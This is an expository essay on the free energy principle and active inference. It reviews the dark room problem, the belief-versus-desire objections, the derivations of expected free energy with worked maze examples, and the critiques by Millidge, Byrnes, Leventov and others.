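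They also asked why a thirsty agent should drink. The agent has predicted that it will drink, and it isn't drinking, but it could remove the mismatch by dropping the prediction, which is often easier than finding water. Making the prediction impossible to revise would solve this, but people do revise it when they go without water during a religious fast or learn that the supply is contaminated. Writing the exceptions into the prediction doesn't help much, since nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals.

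Two groups replied in the same journal. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argued that a successful agent must be optimistic. Its model keeps predicting adequate blood glucose throughout a famine, and the unfulfilled prediction makes it forage. They appealed to precision, the inverse of variance, which measures the confidence placed in a prediction or signal. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from parents and peers. A hunger striker's social expectations temporarily have higher precision than hunger signals. This explanation fits the case, but it would be more convincing if precision could be measured independently of whether the striker eats.

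Seth, Millidge and colleagues argued instead in *Curious Inferences* that leaving the dark room increases prediction error for a while, but an agent that learns about the world can predict it better later. Expected free energy includes a term for this gain in information.

Sun and Firestone answered both groups in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. They countered the appeal to bodily needs by imagining a "Homeostatic Room", where an intravenous drip and a thermostat keep every bodily variable at its proper level. Few people would want to stay there. Sun and Firestone anticipate the objection that people also predict friends and hikes, but they reply that this only moves the desires into the predictions. Being optimistic means expecting what one wants. An ascetic who looks forward to a day of solitary meditation is as optimistic as someone who looks forward to a feast, and they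 differ only in what they desire. Evolution can't explain that difference, because it would hardly have favored the ascetic's wishes.

They then turned to predictions that people hope will prove false. Someone who knows he tends to drink too much may predict that he will do so tonight, and so take less cash with him. If predictions drive action, this one should instead make him drink too much, and friends who heard it should buy him drinks to reduce their own prediction errors. Similarly, an investor who expects a crash does not try to cause one.

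Appealing to precision does not obviously solve this problem. Van de Cruys and his co-authors could say that the man's prediction of drunkenness has too little precision to move his arm. But precision measures confidence, and the more confident he is that he will drink too much, the more precautions he is likely to take. A supporter might answer that only precise predictions about the body's own position and movement produce action, which is how Van de Cruys and colleagues explain bodily movement. The supporter would then have to explain why the man's brain predicts an arm leaving the banknotes in the drawer when he firmly expects to be drunk by midnight, and the natural explanation is that he doesn't want to be drunk.

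Sun and Firestone complained that Seth and his co-authors never say how long the long run is. People reread poems they know by heart, and a terminally ill patient may take the trip she has always dreamed of. Neither activity seems aimed at making better predictions later.

### Whether a desire can be a prediction

The drinker's case leads to a more general objection. On a view associated with the philosopher David Hume, explaining an action requires both a belief and a desire. Believing that there is water in the jug doesn't move someone to drink unless they are thirsty, and thirst alone doesn't direct them to the jug. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) describe predictive processing as anti-Humean because it tries to explain action with probabilistic beliefs alone. Philosophers often call the difference between beliefs and desires a difference in direction of fit, meaning that a belief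 should change when it doesn't match the world, whereas a person with an unmet desire tries to change the world.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark say there is "no essential difference" between desires and predictions. In their view, direction of fit is a matter of degree and depends on precision. A child's view of herself as brilliant at mathematics is something like a goal, but it becomes more like an ordinary belief when poor results lead her to revise it.

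If an animal eats because it expects to be well fed, that same expectation biases its estimate of how hungry it is. For bell-shaped distributions, Bayes' rule averages the expectation and the evidence, weighting each by its precision. Suppose an animal expects a blood glucose of 5 millimoles per litre and its internal sensors indicate 3. If the expectation is nine times as precise as the signal, the revised estimate is 4.8. The animal still expects to be well fed, so the mismatch persists and could make it forage, but it has almost lost track of how hungry it is. If the signal is nine times as precise as the expectation, the estimate is 3.2. The animal then knows it is starving, but it has given up most of the expectation that was supposed to make it eat.

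One number cannot be both a record of the shortage and a target. A model with several levels could keep the target at one level and the record at another, but then the animal has two states with different functions, which is what Hume's followers said it needed.

Yon, Heyes and Press made this point in 2020 in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*. They accepted that a single principle of minimising the mismatch between expectation and reality could help unify cognitive science with other natural sciences, but argued that the principle leaves key elements of cognition and behaviour unexplained.

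The most useful reply is Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer's 2022 paper, *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*. They distinguish models of decisions, which contain something like desires, from models of motor control, which need not. A decision model has terms for what the agent wants and how strongly it wants it, even though these terms are written as probabilities. They demonstrated this with simulated agents that leave a dark room for different reasons.

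The separate preference distribution in van Oostrum and colleagues' formulation is a term of this kind, and it explains why the hungry animal looks for food. Suppose the animal has a 0.1 chance of finding food if it stays where it is and a 0.3 chance if it searches. Its preference distribution gives 0.95 to being fed and 0.05 to being hungry. The divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones, which active inference calls risk, is 2.376 nats for staying and 1.502 for searching. The animal therefore searches, even though it expects to go hungry either way. The formulation also explains the man with too little cash in his pocket, because his forecast of drunkenness doesn't alter his preference for sobriety.

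However, the solution changes what "reducing surprise" means. Under the searching animal's forecast, finding food has a surprise of 1.204 nats and going hungry has only 0.357, so the animal is trying to bring about the more surprising outcome. Finding food is less surprising than going hungry only under the preference distribution, where the values are 0.051 and 2.996 nats. The gap between what the animal predicts and what it prefers motivates it to act. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar distinction. Free energy without preferences is lowest when the agent's beliefs fit its environment, but when preferences are included, the minimum also depends on whether the agent gets what it prefers.

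Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, raises a separate objection about speed to theories in which the brain passes only prediction errors up to its higher levels. Suppose you open the front door and find an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the prediction was wrong, the brain must guess again and again, and an animal facing a lion has no time for that. If the signal specifies the whole difference between the prediction and the elephant, it takes as much capacity as a description of the elephant would, so sending only the error saves nothing. Klein adds that Conant and Ashby, whose theorem Friston cites in support of his principle, called control by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". Klein's argument counts against some proposals about how brains work, but it doesn't affect an agent that compares its options with explicit preferences before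 it acts.

### What each side has conceded

Although the exchange has been heated, the critics have conceded several points. Thornton agreed at the outset that adaptation can be viewed as a process of reducing surprise, and doubted only that this explains it. Sun and Firestone acknowledge that explanations by desire can also be accused of circularity. Van de Cruys and his co-authors had pointed out that "because we want to act charitably" is not much of an answer to why people give to charity. Klein accepts that models based on prediction error succeed in particular areas, such as motor control and early vision.

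Friston told Clark that a principle of minimum surprise is a truism on its own. He said the free energy bound does have explanatory power, because it implies that adaptive agents must perform some kind of perceptual inference. Thornton couldn't see how even a good way of bounding surprise was relevant to whether reducing surprise prolongs life. Seth and colleagues ask whether their approach will extend to rollercoasters and poetry, and answer, "In the details, perhaps not." According to Sun and Firestone, Clark regards people's drive for self-actualisation as the most challenging form of the dark room problem.

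*Controlled Optimism* makes the concession that matters most for safety. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark write that all of an organism's behaviour must follow from minimising long-term prediction error, but only once someone has specified its body, niche and initial expectations about the states it should inhabit. They link those expectations to what the organism needs to stay alive. Minimising error does not guarantee this link, so a rabbit born expecting to be chased by foxes would go looking for them.

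## The case that expected free energy supplies the missing motives

Supporters of active inference agree that explaining present sensations doesn't tell an agent what to do next. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) therefore applies variational free energy only to what the agent has already sensed and uses expected free energy to score its plans. If this works, expected free energy gives an agent reasons to eat and to look around, which critics could not find in surprise reduction alone.

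### From beliefs to plans

A policy, π, is a sequence of future actions. For each policy, the agent starts from its belief about the present state and uses its model of how actions change hidden states to predict the states that would follow, q(s|π). It then uses the likelihood to predict what it would observe, q(o|π).

The agent compares these forecasts with its preference distribution, c(o), which gives a high probability to observations the agent wants and a low one to those it doesn't. Da Costa and his co-authors call this an "optimism bias" in the agent's model. A designer can convert utilities into preferences, because the log of an outcome's preference probability is its utility, up to a constant. An outcome worth one unit more than another is therefore about 2.718 times as probable under the preference distribution.

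An agent can prefer what it doesn't predict, as the hungry animal did when it searched for food it didn't expect to find, so its preference distribution is not a forecast. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues point out that some earlier papers equated the preferences with the probability that the generative model gives to an observation. They instead define a forecast distribution for predictions and a target distribution for preferences.

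In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025), a policy's probability falls exponentially as its expected free energy rises. A policy whose expected free energy is 0.693 lower than another's is twice as likely, if the agent has no habits that favour either.

### Two readings of one score

For a policy with a single step, expected free energy is

G(π) = E[ ln q(s|π) − ln q(s|o, π) − ln c(o) ]

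where E[…] is an average over the states and observations that the agent predicts, and q(s|o, π) is the belief it would hold after observing o. Grouping the two beliefs together gives

G(π) = −E[ ln c(o) ] − E[ D( q(s|o, π) ‖ q(s|π) ) ]

The first part is the negative of the expected log preference, so it is low when the agent predicts outcomes it prefers. The second part subtracts the expected information gain, which is how far, on average, the observation would move the agent's belief about the hidden state.

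The other reading follows from Bayes' rule, by which q(s|o, π) / q(s|π) equals p(o|s) / q(o|π). Substituting the second ratio for the first gives

G(π) = D( q(o|π) ‖ c(o) ) − E[ ln p(o|s) ]

The first part is now risk, the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. The second is ambiguity, the average uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. A bathroom scale that gives a different weight each time the same person steps on it has high ambiguity, because she could not predict the reading even if she knew her true weight.

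The two readings are equal for any preferences over observations if the policy affects observations only through the hidden states and the agent would update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. They can differ if the agent's inference is approximate or if its preferences are about hidden states.

### A cue, a dark room and a lamp

Suppose a rat is in a maze with food at the end of one arm and an electrified plate at the end of the other. The food is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The rat can look at a coloured card that shows which side the food is on, stay in a dark chamber, watch a lamp that flickers at random, or pick an arm blindly. Food has a utility of 2, a shock −6, and every other observation 0.

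If the rat picks an arm, its expected utility is half of 2 plus half of −6, or −2. Either way, it learns where the food is, so it gains ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information. Its expected free energy is 2 − 0.693, or 1.307. The card provides the same information without the danger. The lamp is as unpredictable as the card, but its flickering has nothing to do with the food.

| Plan | Expected utility | Information gain | Expected free energy | Risk | Ambiguity |
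|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the card | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 1.824 | 0 |
| Stay in the dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.517 | 0 |
| Watch the lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.824 | 0.693 |
| Pick an arm | −2 | 0.693 | 1.307 | 3.824 | 0 |

For every plan, risk plus ambiguity exceeds the expected free energy by 2.517, the constant that turns the utilities into probabilities adding up to 1. It doesn't affect the ranking. If the rat takes the plan with the lowest score, it reads the card. If it draws a plan at random in the way Friston and his co-authors describe, it reads the card 44% of the time, chooses the dark chamber and the lamp 22% of the time each, and enters each arm 6% of the time.

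This answers the dark room problem. The rat leaves the dark although nothing there is unpleasant, and it distinguishes information from noise. An agent that only sought surprising sensations would be drawn to the lamp as much as to the card.

The answer depends on the numbers, though. If the dark chamber were comfortable enough to have a utility of 1, it would score −1 and the rat would stay there. One nat of information always offsets one unit of utility, so the designer sets the strength of the rat's curiosity by choosing the scale of the utilities. (If the utilities were a hundred times larger, information would hardly count.)

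A second look at the card would score 0, because the rat would already know the answer. Friston and colleagues argue that no fixed table of values for places in the maze could reproduce the rat's choices, since the maze and the card are the same both times. They conclude that an agent can learn to infer but "cannot learn to be curious", because the value of an observation changes with everything the agent learns. Their argument rules out fixed values for states of the world, but not assigning values to the rat's states of belief.

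Their 2025 paper distinguishes three kinds of information: information about the present state, such as which side the food is on; about the model's parameters, such as how reliable the card is; and about the model's structure. In the task they simulate, an agent must discover the rule that determines the correct choice among three balls, and it has to look at a ball to see its colour. The agent looks at the ball whose colour would best distinguish between the rules it is still considering.

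### Using what the cue reveals

The rat's calculation covers one step and includes only the card's value as information. But the card is useful mainly because the rat can then go to the food. Simple versions of active inference leave this out because their planning is open-loop, meaning each policy is a fixed sequence of actions that cannot depend on what the agent sees along the way.

The policy "read the card, then go left" scores −0.693 on the first step and 1.307 on the second. The second score is the same as it would be without the card, because the food is still equally likely to be on either side when averaged over both colours. The total of 0.614 is worse than the score for spending both steps in the dark. "Read the card, then go right" does no better, and there is no policy "read the card, then go where the food is". A planner that scores every step separately would also give −1.386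 to reading the card twice, because it counts the same information both times.

In 2021 Friston and others proposed a remedy called sophisticated inference, which Champion and colleagues describe as a form of backward induction. For each observation it might make, the agent works out what it would then believe and which action would then be best. It adds the average score of these later actions to the score of the first one. If the rat reads the card, it will know where the food is and can score −2 at the second step by going there. Reading the card therefore scores −0.693 − 2, or −2.693. Staying in the dark scores only −0.693, because the best second step is then to read the card.

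This changes what the rat does when the dark chamber has a utility of 1. An open-loop rat stays there for both steps and scores −2. A rat that uses sophisticated inference still reads the card, because doing so scores −2.693, which is lower than −2.

With this improvement, planning requires more computation. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million fixed sequences, and an agent that also considers every possible observation has many more branches to search. Champion and colleagues mention tree-search methods that explore only the promising branches.

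It also weakens the claim that agents need a separate motive for seeking information. Suppose the dark chamber is worth 0 again and the rat cares only about utility, but plans in this way. Reading the card and then eating gives it 2, while any plan that starts in the dark or with a blind guess gives it 0 on average, so the rat reads the card without any curiosity. The information term makes a difference when the agent can't foresee how it will use what it learns, or when it would use it only after the last step it considers.

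*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) compares a simulated active inference agent with a rival that maximises expected reward but looks only one step ahead. Each starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze and has two steps. One upper arm pays $1,000 for each step spent there, the other costs $1,000, and a cue at the bottom shows which is which. The active inference agent visits the cue and then collects the money. The rival finds all four locations equally good at first, so it chooses at random and stays in the middle a quarter of the time. A reward-maximiser that planned both steps would never stay in the middle, because reading the cue and then collecting the money earns $1,000 for certain, while staying put and then guessing earns nothing on average.

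### Preferring states or preferring observations

Many active inference models define preferences over hidden states instead of observations. Risk is then the divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones, and ambiguity is unchanged. The two versions can lead to quite different behaviour.

Suppose a householder has a gas detector that reads "clear" 60% of the time in clean air and 40% of the time when there is gas. Her preference distribution gives clean air a probability of 0.9, which implies a probability of 0.58 for a "clear" reading. One plan leaves an even chance of gas, and another guarantees clean air. The risk calculated over states is 0.511 nats for the first plan and 0.105 for the second. If risk is calculated over readings instead, it falls to 0.013 for the first plan and 0.001 for the second. The ambiguity is the same for both plans, so an agent that cares about readings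 is nearly indifferent between them because the detector is bad.

Champion and colleagues show that some preferences over observations don't correspond to any preferences over states. If the householder wanted the detector to read "clear" 80% of the time, no probabilities of clean air and gas would produce that rate, because even clean air gives "clear" only 60% of the time. Solving the equations for the preferred states gives 2 and −1, which can't be probabilities. The paper's example uses the same numbers but doesn't name the two states. A designer can choose any preferences over observations only if each observation identifies one state and each state produces one observation.

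Champion and colleagues analyze four formulas that researchers use for expected free energy. Risk over observations plus ambiguity always equals the formula with information gain. Risk over states plus ambiguity equals a fourth formula, which favors plans that keep a wide range of states within reach. If the preferences are compatible, this second pair is never lower than the first. A theorist can therefore start from risk over observations and recover the other three formulas, two of them only as upper bounds, but Champion and colleagues find no rigorous justification for starting there. The literature justifies starting from risk over states by assuming that the agent aims to reach its preferred states, but this approach recovers only two of the four formulas.

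They stress that people have built working agents with both versions. A program needs only one kind of preference, and the difficulty arises when someone wants both kinds or treats the two versions as interchangeable. They consider preferences over states safer in principle. But when an agent learns its hidden states with a neural network, people may be unable to interpret those states, and the designer then has little choice but to specify preferences over observations.

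Champion and colleagues leave open whether the choice affects behaviour, and the rat example shows that it can. Suppose the rat's utilities are assigned to hidden states, each combining the rat's location with the food's. Being near the card or in the dark chamber has a utility of 0 whichever side the food is on. Both plans leave the rat equally uncertain about the hidden state before it observes anything, so their risk is equal. Neither has any ambiguity, because the card's colour follows from the food's location and the dark chamber always looks the same. The plans therefore tie, and the rat no longer has a reason to read the card.

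The T-maze agent of Da Costa and colleagues has preferences of this kind. They say it goes to the cue first because doing so has lower ambiguity than staying in the middle. Under their definition, both have zero ambiguity, because the locations of the agent and the money fully determine what the agent sees in either place. Low ambiguity means that observations are predictable from states, which is as true of a dark room as of a cue. Only the formula with information gain, or its equivalent with risk over observations, distinguishes a cue from a dark room.

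### Where the curiosity comes from

Researchers in machine learning often make an agent explore by adding a bonus for novelty to its reward. Supporters of active inference say that their agents need no such bonus, because curiosity follows from minimising future free energy. They usually start from the premise that if an agent minimises free energy in everything it does, it must also choose its policies that way. Because the agent doesn't yet know what it will observe, it has to minimise the free energy it expects.

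Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept that the argument needs some notion of future free energy, but deny that expected free energy is the natural one. Theirs is the most serious objection to this part of the theory. Variational free energy compares the agent's belief after an observation with its generative model. They carry this into the future by averaging the same comparison over the observations a policy might bring, and call the result the free energy of the future:

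FEF(π) = E[ ln q(s|o, π) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

Here p̃(o, s) is a generative model biased towards what the agent wants. Expected free energy has the same form, except that ln q(s|π), the belief before the observation, replaces ln q(s|o, π), the belief after it. This change makes expected free energy reward information gain, which the free energy of the future penalises. The penalty arises because the free energy of the future, like its present-day counterpart, equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity measures how far an observation moves the agent's belief, and its expected value is the information gain. Millidge and his co-authors therefore describe an agent that minimises the free energy of the future as seeking reward while exploring as little as possible.

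If the rat has no preferences, its model is unbiased and its inference is exact, the free energy of the future is the average surprise. Reading the card and watching the lamp both score 0.693, because the rat can predict neither the colour nor the flicker. The dark chamber scores 0, so a rat that minimises the free energy of the future chooses it, and the dark-room problem remains.

Once the rat has preferences, the penalty for reading the card depends on how one builds the biased model. If the rat's utilities take the place of accuracy, reading the card scores 0.693 and staying in the dark scores 0, so the rat stays in the dark. But Millidge and colleagues define expected free energy with a biased model that multiplies the preference for an observation by the agent's later belief. If the free energy of the future uses the same model, the two beliefs cancel and only the expected log preference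 remains, so the card and the dark chamber tie at 0. In both versions, the rat gains nothing from learning where the food is.

The expected free energy is exactly the free energy of the future minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity is "present by construction", meaning that someone has put it in, much as an engineer adds a novelty bonus.

They also show that the free energy of the future, like variational free energy, is an upper bound on surprise, in this case the surprise that the agent expects under its preferences. Expected free energy is normally a lower bound, since it equals that expected surprise minus the information gain. For the card, the expected surprise is 0 on the utility scale and the expected free energy is −0.693. An agent can lower the second number by finding a more informative card, without reducing the first at all. (The bound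 can reverse if the agent's inference is so poor that its errors exceed what it expects to learn.)

Millidge and colleagues propose their own objective, the free energy of the expected future. It uses a truthful model that predicts what will happen and a biased model that describes what the agent wants, and scores a policy by the divergence between them. The formula contains the same information gain as expected free energy. It also reduces to ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so the agent can perceive and plan with one objective. They suggest one could argue that the free energy principle requires this objective, but they leave open which formula, if any, the principle does require.

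With exact inference, this repair reduces the free energy of the expected future to risk over observations, with no ambiguity term. In the rat's table, the card and the lamp both have a risk of 1.824, so the rat would be as willing to watch random flickering as to find out where the food is. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that their formula attracts an agent to states with uncertain observations, and describe this as a further exploratory term, but here it distracts the rat from finding the food.

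None of this makes expected free energy a bad objective, and Millidge and colleagues say their results don't argue against using it. They expect a principled account of exploration would have to connect several time steps and include learning, so that an agent gathers information now to use later. The rat that plans ahead and reads the card to get the food is a small example, but reducing surprise plays no part in its reason for reading the card.

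### Attempts to put it on firmer ground

Da Costa and colleagues try to derive expected free energy from physics without extending variational free energy. They divide the world into external states, the agent's observations and the actions it controls. Their main assumption is that agents are "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed history of the external world determines everything the agent observes and does. They argue that this holds for anything large enough to obey classical mechanics, such as a person.

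The proof, a few lines long, starts from the negative log-probability that the agent will take a particular course of action and uses the rules of probability to rewrite it as an average of four terms. One is the log-probability of the observations given the external history, and another is the log-probability of the actions given that history and the observations. For a precise agent, both probabilities are 1, so their logarithms are 0. The remaining two terms make up the expected free energy, in which the distribution of external histories and observations before the agent's action is known serves as its preferences. So the more probable a course of action is, the lower its expected free energy.

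The result is correct, but it explains less than it seems to, because the "preferences" in it are only a summary of what usually happens. Suppose a man cycles to work on nine days out of ten and drives on the tenth. If the external history determines which he does, the expected free energy of cycling is −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, and that of driving is −ln 0.1, or 2.303 nats. These values reflect only how often he does each, so they would be the same if he hated cycling and did it only because he couldn't afford to drive every day.

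The proof depends on the assumption that the external history fixes what the agent observes. This also removes ambiguity, because no uncertainty about observations remains once the history is known, and only risk is left. Champion and colleagues discuss a 2023 derivation by Friston and others with a similar feature. It applies to systems with almost no random fluctuations, where states and observations carry the same information, so all four formulas agree and the ambiguity term is redundant. Friston and his co-authors keep the term in practical applications so that an agent seeks out unambiguous situations and behaves like the systems in the derivation. This may be good engineering, but it means the designer adds the term for its effects. Champion and colleagues conclude that the relation between the formulas remains open for agents in an uncertain world, where the question of curiosity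 mostly arises.

A more recent approach accepts that ordinary free energy doesn't produce curiosity by itself and changes the generative model so that it does. De Vries, drawing on work he published with others in 2025, starts with a model that predicts the future and adds a preference for certain states. He then adds two "epistemic priors". One favours policies that leave the future state uncertain, and so keep the agent's options open. The other favours states in which observations are predictable. Minimising the variational free energy of this enlarged model gives each policy a probability that falls exponentially with the sum of three quantities:

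- its expected free energy, in the form of risk over states plus ambiguity;
- a complexity cost, which grows as the plan's predicted future departs from what the agent's learnt model predicts;
- a cost for policies that the agent's habits make improbable.

De Vries concludes that planning by expected free energy introduces no new principle, because it is standard variational inference under these modelling assumptions. This answers part of the objection. An engineer can now use the same method and objective for perception and planning. The added complexity penalty is also useful because it discourages plans that depend on speculative predictions.

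But the curiosity now comes from the epistemic priors, which don't follow from the free energy principle. These priors are also unusual. A prior of 0.2 for rain is fixed before the agent sees the evidence, whereas de Vries defines the epistemic priors in terms of the agent's current predictions, so they change whenever those predictions do. And because de Vries defines preferences over states, the priors give the card and the dark chamber equal weight. All of the rat's plans leave it equally uncertain about its future state, so the first prior favours none of them. The second gives the lamp half the weight of the card or the dark chamber, which keeps the rat from watching noise but doesn't lead it to the card.

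If the designer left out the epistemic priors, the agent would still minimise variational free energy, but ambiguity would not affect its choices. If the designer instead set the value of the shock to 2 and the food to −6, the rat would read the card just as carefully and then walk to the electrified plate.

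## The case that the principle is too general to say what a system should do

Whether the rat walks to the food or to the electrified plate depends on utilities that its designer chose. Some critics similarly argue that the free energy principle as a whole covers so many systems that we can't use it to predict what any one of them will do, let alone to decide what it should do.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, makes this case most plainly in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He accepts that the human cortex predicts its input and corrects itself when it is wrong. He also doesn't object to the hypothesis that the cortex and thalamus together carry out approximate Bayesian inference, because it is about particular parts of the brain and could be false. He objects to a principle that is supposed to explain the whole brain, including the brainstem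 circuit that regulates heart rate, and that applies equally well to bacteria.

### A theorem that rules out very little

Byrnes calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and says that its supporters agree, as Friston did in his exchange with Thornton and Clark. He doesn't think this alone discredits it, because every proven theorem, including Fermat's Last Theorem, is a tautology in the sense that it only spells out what its premises contain. Here the premises are roughly that a thing keeps its internal conditions steady and its body intact. Anyone who accepts these premises can derive their consequences without mentioning free energy, so Byrnes asks whether the principle makes any of them easier to derive.

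Noether's theorem, which links every symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity, passes this test. A physicist trying to prove from scratch that a molecule drifting in empty space keeps its angular momentum would end up proving something very like Noether's theorem along the way. Byrnes thinks the free energy principle is more like a piece of mathematical trivia, true but never needed. He knows of no specific claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with it than without it.

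Byrnes also offers a way to check claims that the principle implies organisms do a certain thing. He suggests trying to imagine a very simple organism that stays intact without doing it. For instance, writers often say that an agent learns a model of its environment to minimise free energy. Byrnes imagines an organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings. It would have no use for the ability to learn, yet the principle would apply to it as it does to everything that stays alive. The principle doesn't imply planning either, since a thermostat can hold a room's temperature steady without planning. A supporter could reply that both systems have a model in the minimal sense that their internal states reflect their surroundings, but then "learning a model" no longer means what most readers would expect.

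In the discussion that followed, one commenter defended the principle by comparing it to Hamiltonian mechanics, a general way of writing the laws of motion in terms of positions and momenta. The commenter argued that Hamiltonian mechanics is almost impossible to falsify and applies to atoms and stars alike, yet nobody thinks physicists should give it up. Byrnes replied that stars obey Hamiltonian mechanics and also burn hydrogen, but it would be nonsense to say that they burn hydrogen because of Hamiltonian mechanics. (A white dwarf obeys the same mechanics and has stopped burning hydrogen.) He thought it was the same mistake to say that brains learn because they minimise free energy.

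Another commenter pointed out that the laws of physics apply to everything, so by Byrnes's reasoning they would be a bad starting point for understanding anything. Byrnes admitted that his remark about bacteria had been somewhat unfair, and gave a better reason. The laws of physics, together with the starting conditions, tightly constrain what happens next, whereas an organism can stay intact while doing almost anything, such as turning on the light in a dark room or leaving it off. This is the stronger form of his objection, because a principle that applies to everything can still be informative if it rules a lot out. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines, for example, but the free energy principle rules out things no one expected to exist, namely things that last without staying in their typical states.

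Byrnes illustrates his complaint that the principle is unhelpful by asking what happens if two thermostats, say one set to 18°C and the other to 21°C, control the same heater. If the heater runs only when both call for heat, the room settles at about 18°C. If it runs when either does, the room settles at about 21°C. Anyone who thinks of thermostats as feedback controllers can work this out in seconds. Someone who thinks of each thermostat as "predicting" its own temperature has two conflicting predictions, and must look at the wiring to find out which one will come true. Byrnes bets that even researchers who have modelled such systems with active inference would answer by thinking of the thermostats as feedback controllers.

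He thinks this use of "predict" also hides an important difference. A weather-forecasting computer produces a signal now that should match a later one, and its makers revise the model when the two disagree. A thermostat does nothing like this. If we say both predict, the word no longer distinguishes a thermostat from the cortex, which can build a detailed model of the world and consult it when planning.

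### Leventov's reply

Roman Leventov, who defends active inference, answered Byrnes point by point. He agrees that the principle is a tautology, and adds that under it even a rock "learns" the temperature of its surroundings by warming and cooling with them. But he regards active inference as a substantive theory of agency because, unlike the principle, it assumes that the agent has beliefs about the future as well as the present and chooses its actions by minimising expected free energy relative to those beliefs. Leventov complains that the literature glosses over these added assumptions, often by calling active inference a corollary of the principle. He prefers to say that the principle inspired it.

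This is a large concession because, if Leventov is right, everything that makes an active inference agent prefer one future to another lies outside the principle. He himself says that the principle doesn't have to explain where an agent's goals come from.

Leventov doesn't apply the distinction consistently, though. Byrnes asked him for an example of something the principle covers that is not an active inference agent, and suggested a room with a thermostat and a heater. Leventov answered that calling this system an active inference agent is unhelpful but not incorrect, since feedback control is a special case of the more general theory. But a thermostat has no beliefs about tomorrow's temperature and doesn't compare plans. If it still counts as an active inference agent, the two extra assumptions exclude hardly anything, and active inference is nearly as empty as the principle. If the assumptions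 mean what they appear to mean, the thermostat doesn't count, and active inference might be false of some animals too. Leventov's own doubts fit the second reading. He expects active inference to fail as a general theory of agency, because most thinking systems hold beliefs that can't be combined into a single coherent probability distribution.

Byrnes also objects to treating perception and action as one process. An agent can learn from its senses what it should have predicted, but when an action fails, nothing shows which other action would have worked, so the agent has to learn by trial and error. He concludes that the brain must use at least partly different algorithms for the two, even if one equation covers both. Leventov accepts that the algorithms may be separate, but argues that they work together in one animal and that researchers should also study the combined system. Both can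 be right, because an equation can describe the whole system without describing how each part learns.

Leventov's main argument for generality is that it is useful when nobody knows how a system will work. Future AI systems may have designs nobody has thought of yet, and a concept such as reward, which belongs to reinforcement learning, may not apply to them. A more abstract theory would let researchers discuss goals and agency in advance. Byrnes responds with an imaginary lizard whose brain runs a textbook reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward for staying close to a certain temperature. He thinks an observer who has found this algorithm understands the lizard much better than one who says that it "predicts" a constant temperature. Leventov agrees that the algorithm gives the more precise account, but still sees value in the broader view.

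The broader view may help in comparing lizards with other systems, but it is a poor guide to what this lizard will do when something changes. Suppose a second lizard stays at the same temperature by following a fixed route to a warm rock. Under the broader view, both lizards "predict" that they will stay warm. But if someone moves the rock, the first lizard can learn where it went, while the second will walk to where it used to be.

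Jeff Beck, another defender, welcomes the tautology because he sees the principle as an attempt at a definition. Mathematicians once assumed that any property defines a set, and found that this led to contradictions only when they tried to formalise it. Beck suspects that everyday talk of beliefs and agents may hide similar problems, and thinks a precise account of how matter can have a belief would expose them. Byrnes answers that if he understood a robot's algorithm well enough, he could predict everything it did without deciding whether it had beliefs. Beck's project may still be worthwhile, but we couldn't work out what an agent should do from a definition of an agent alone.

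### Pseudo-theory and the problem of relevance

*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a 2025 preprint, makes a harsher version of the charge, calling the principle "fundamentally unscientific". It accuses supporters of relabelling ordinary feedback control as active inference and of counting every possible result as evidence in their favour. It says the principle has not produced "a single novel, testable, and non-retrofit prediction" about the brain or behaviour, and calls on scientists to retire it at once.

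Experiments cannot support a tautology, so it is fair to criticise anyone who cites them as evidence for the principle itself. But the charge that there have been no new predictions is about the record of active inference, and one good counterexample would refute it. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports a milder concern, that active inference's predictions may not differ enough from those of other theories, but it describes active inference as falsifiable and mentions recent attempts to test it against its rivals.

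In *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, Gomez-Marin worries that by trying to understand everything in principle, "we may explain nothing in practice". *What active inference still can't do* (2025) identifies one such gap, which philosophers call the frame problem or the problem of relevance. People can pick out what matters even in a new situation and ignore the rest, and no one has fully explained how.

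A man who smells smoke in his kitchen attends to the pan, the gas tap and the child asleep upstairs, and ignores the pattern on the tiles and the song on the radio. An active inference agent could score plans by expected free energy here only if its model already contained the tap and the child. In the last section's example, the modeller gave the rat four plans and specified which facts about the maze could vary. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a kitchen allow more than a billion possible situations, and an agent that checked every fact to see whether it mattered would be too slow to put out the fire.

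Supporters have tried to explain relevance through prior probabilities, the precision of prediction errors and planning. *What active inference still can't do* finds a recent account of this kind, and earlier ones, inadequate. It also says that no other framework in cognitive science has solved the problem. The failure therefore counts against the claim that active inference explains all of cognition, but it gives no reason to prefer a competitor. The failure also matters for safety, because a hazard missing from an agent's model doesn't affect how the agent scores its plans.

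### What "as if" means

Defenders reply that people should judge a principle by the models it helps them build. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) make this reply in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* while answering a related charge. Critics had accused supporters of confusing the map with the territory by describing a cell mathematically as making inferences and then concluding that it really makes them.

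Ramstead and his co-authors answer that they keep two models apart. The scientist's model covers the whole system, including the cell and its surroundings. In it, the inside of the cell tracks the outside and so behaves as if it were a map, but the cell need not literally perform any inference. They use "belief" in a very thin sense, in which anything that estimates a statistic of something else has beliefs about it, and they concede that "estimator" might be a better word.

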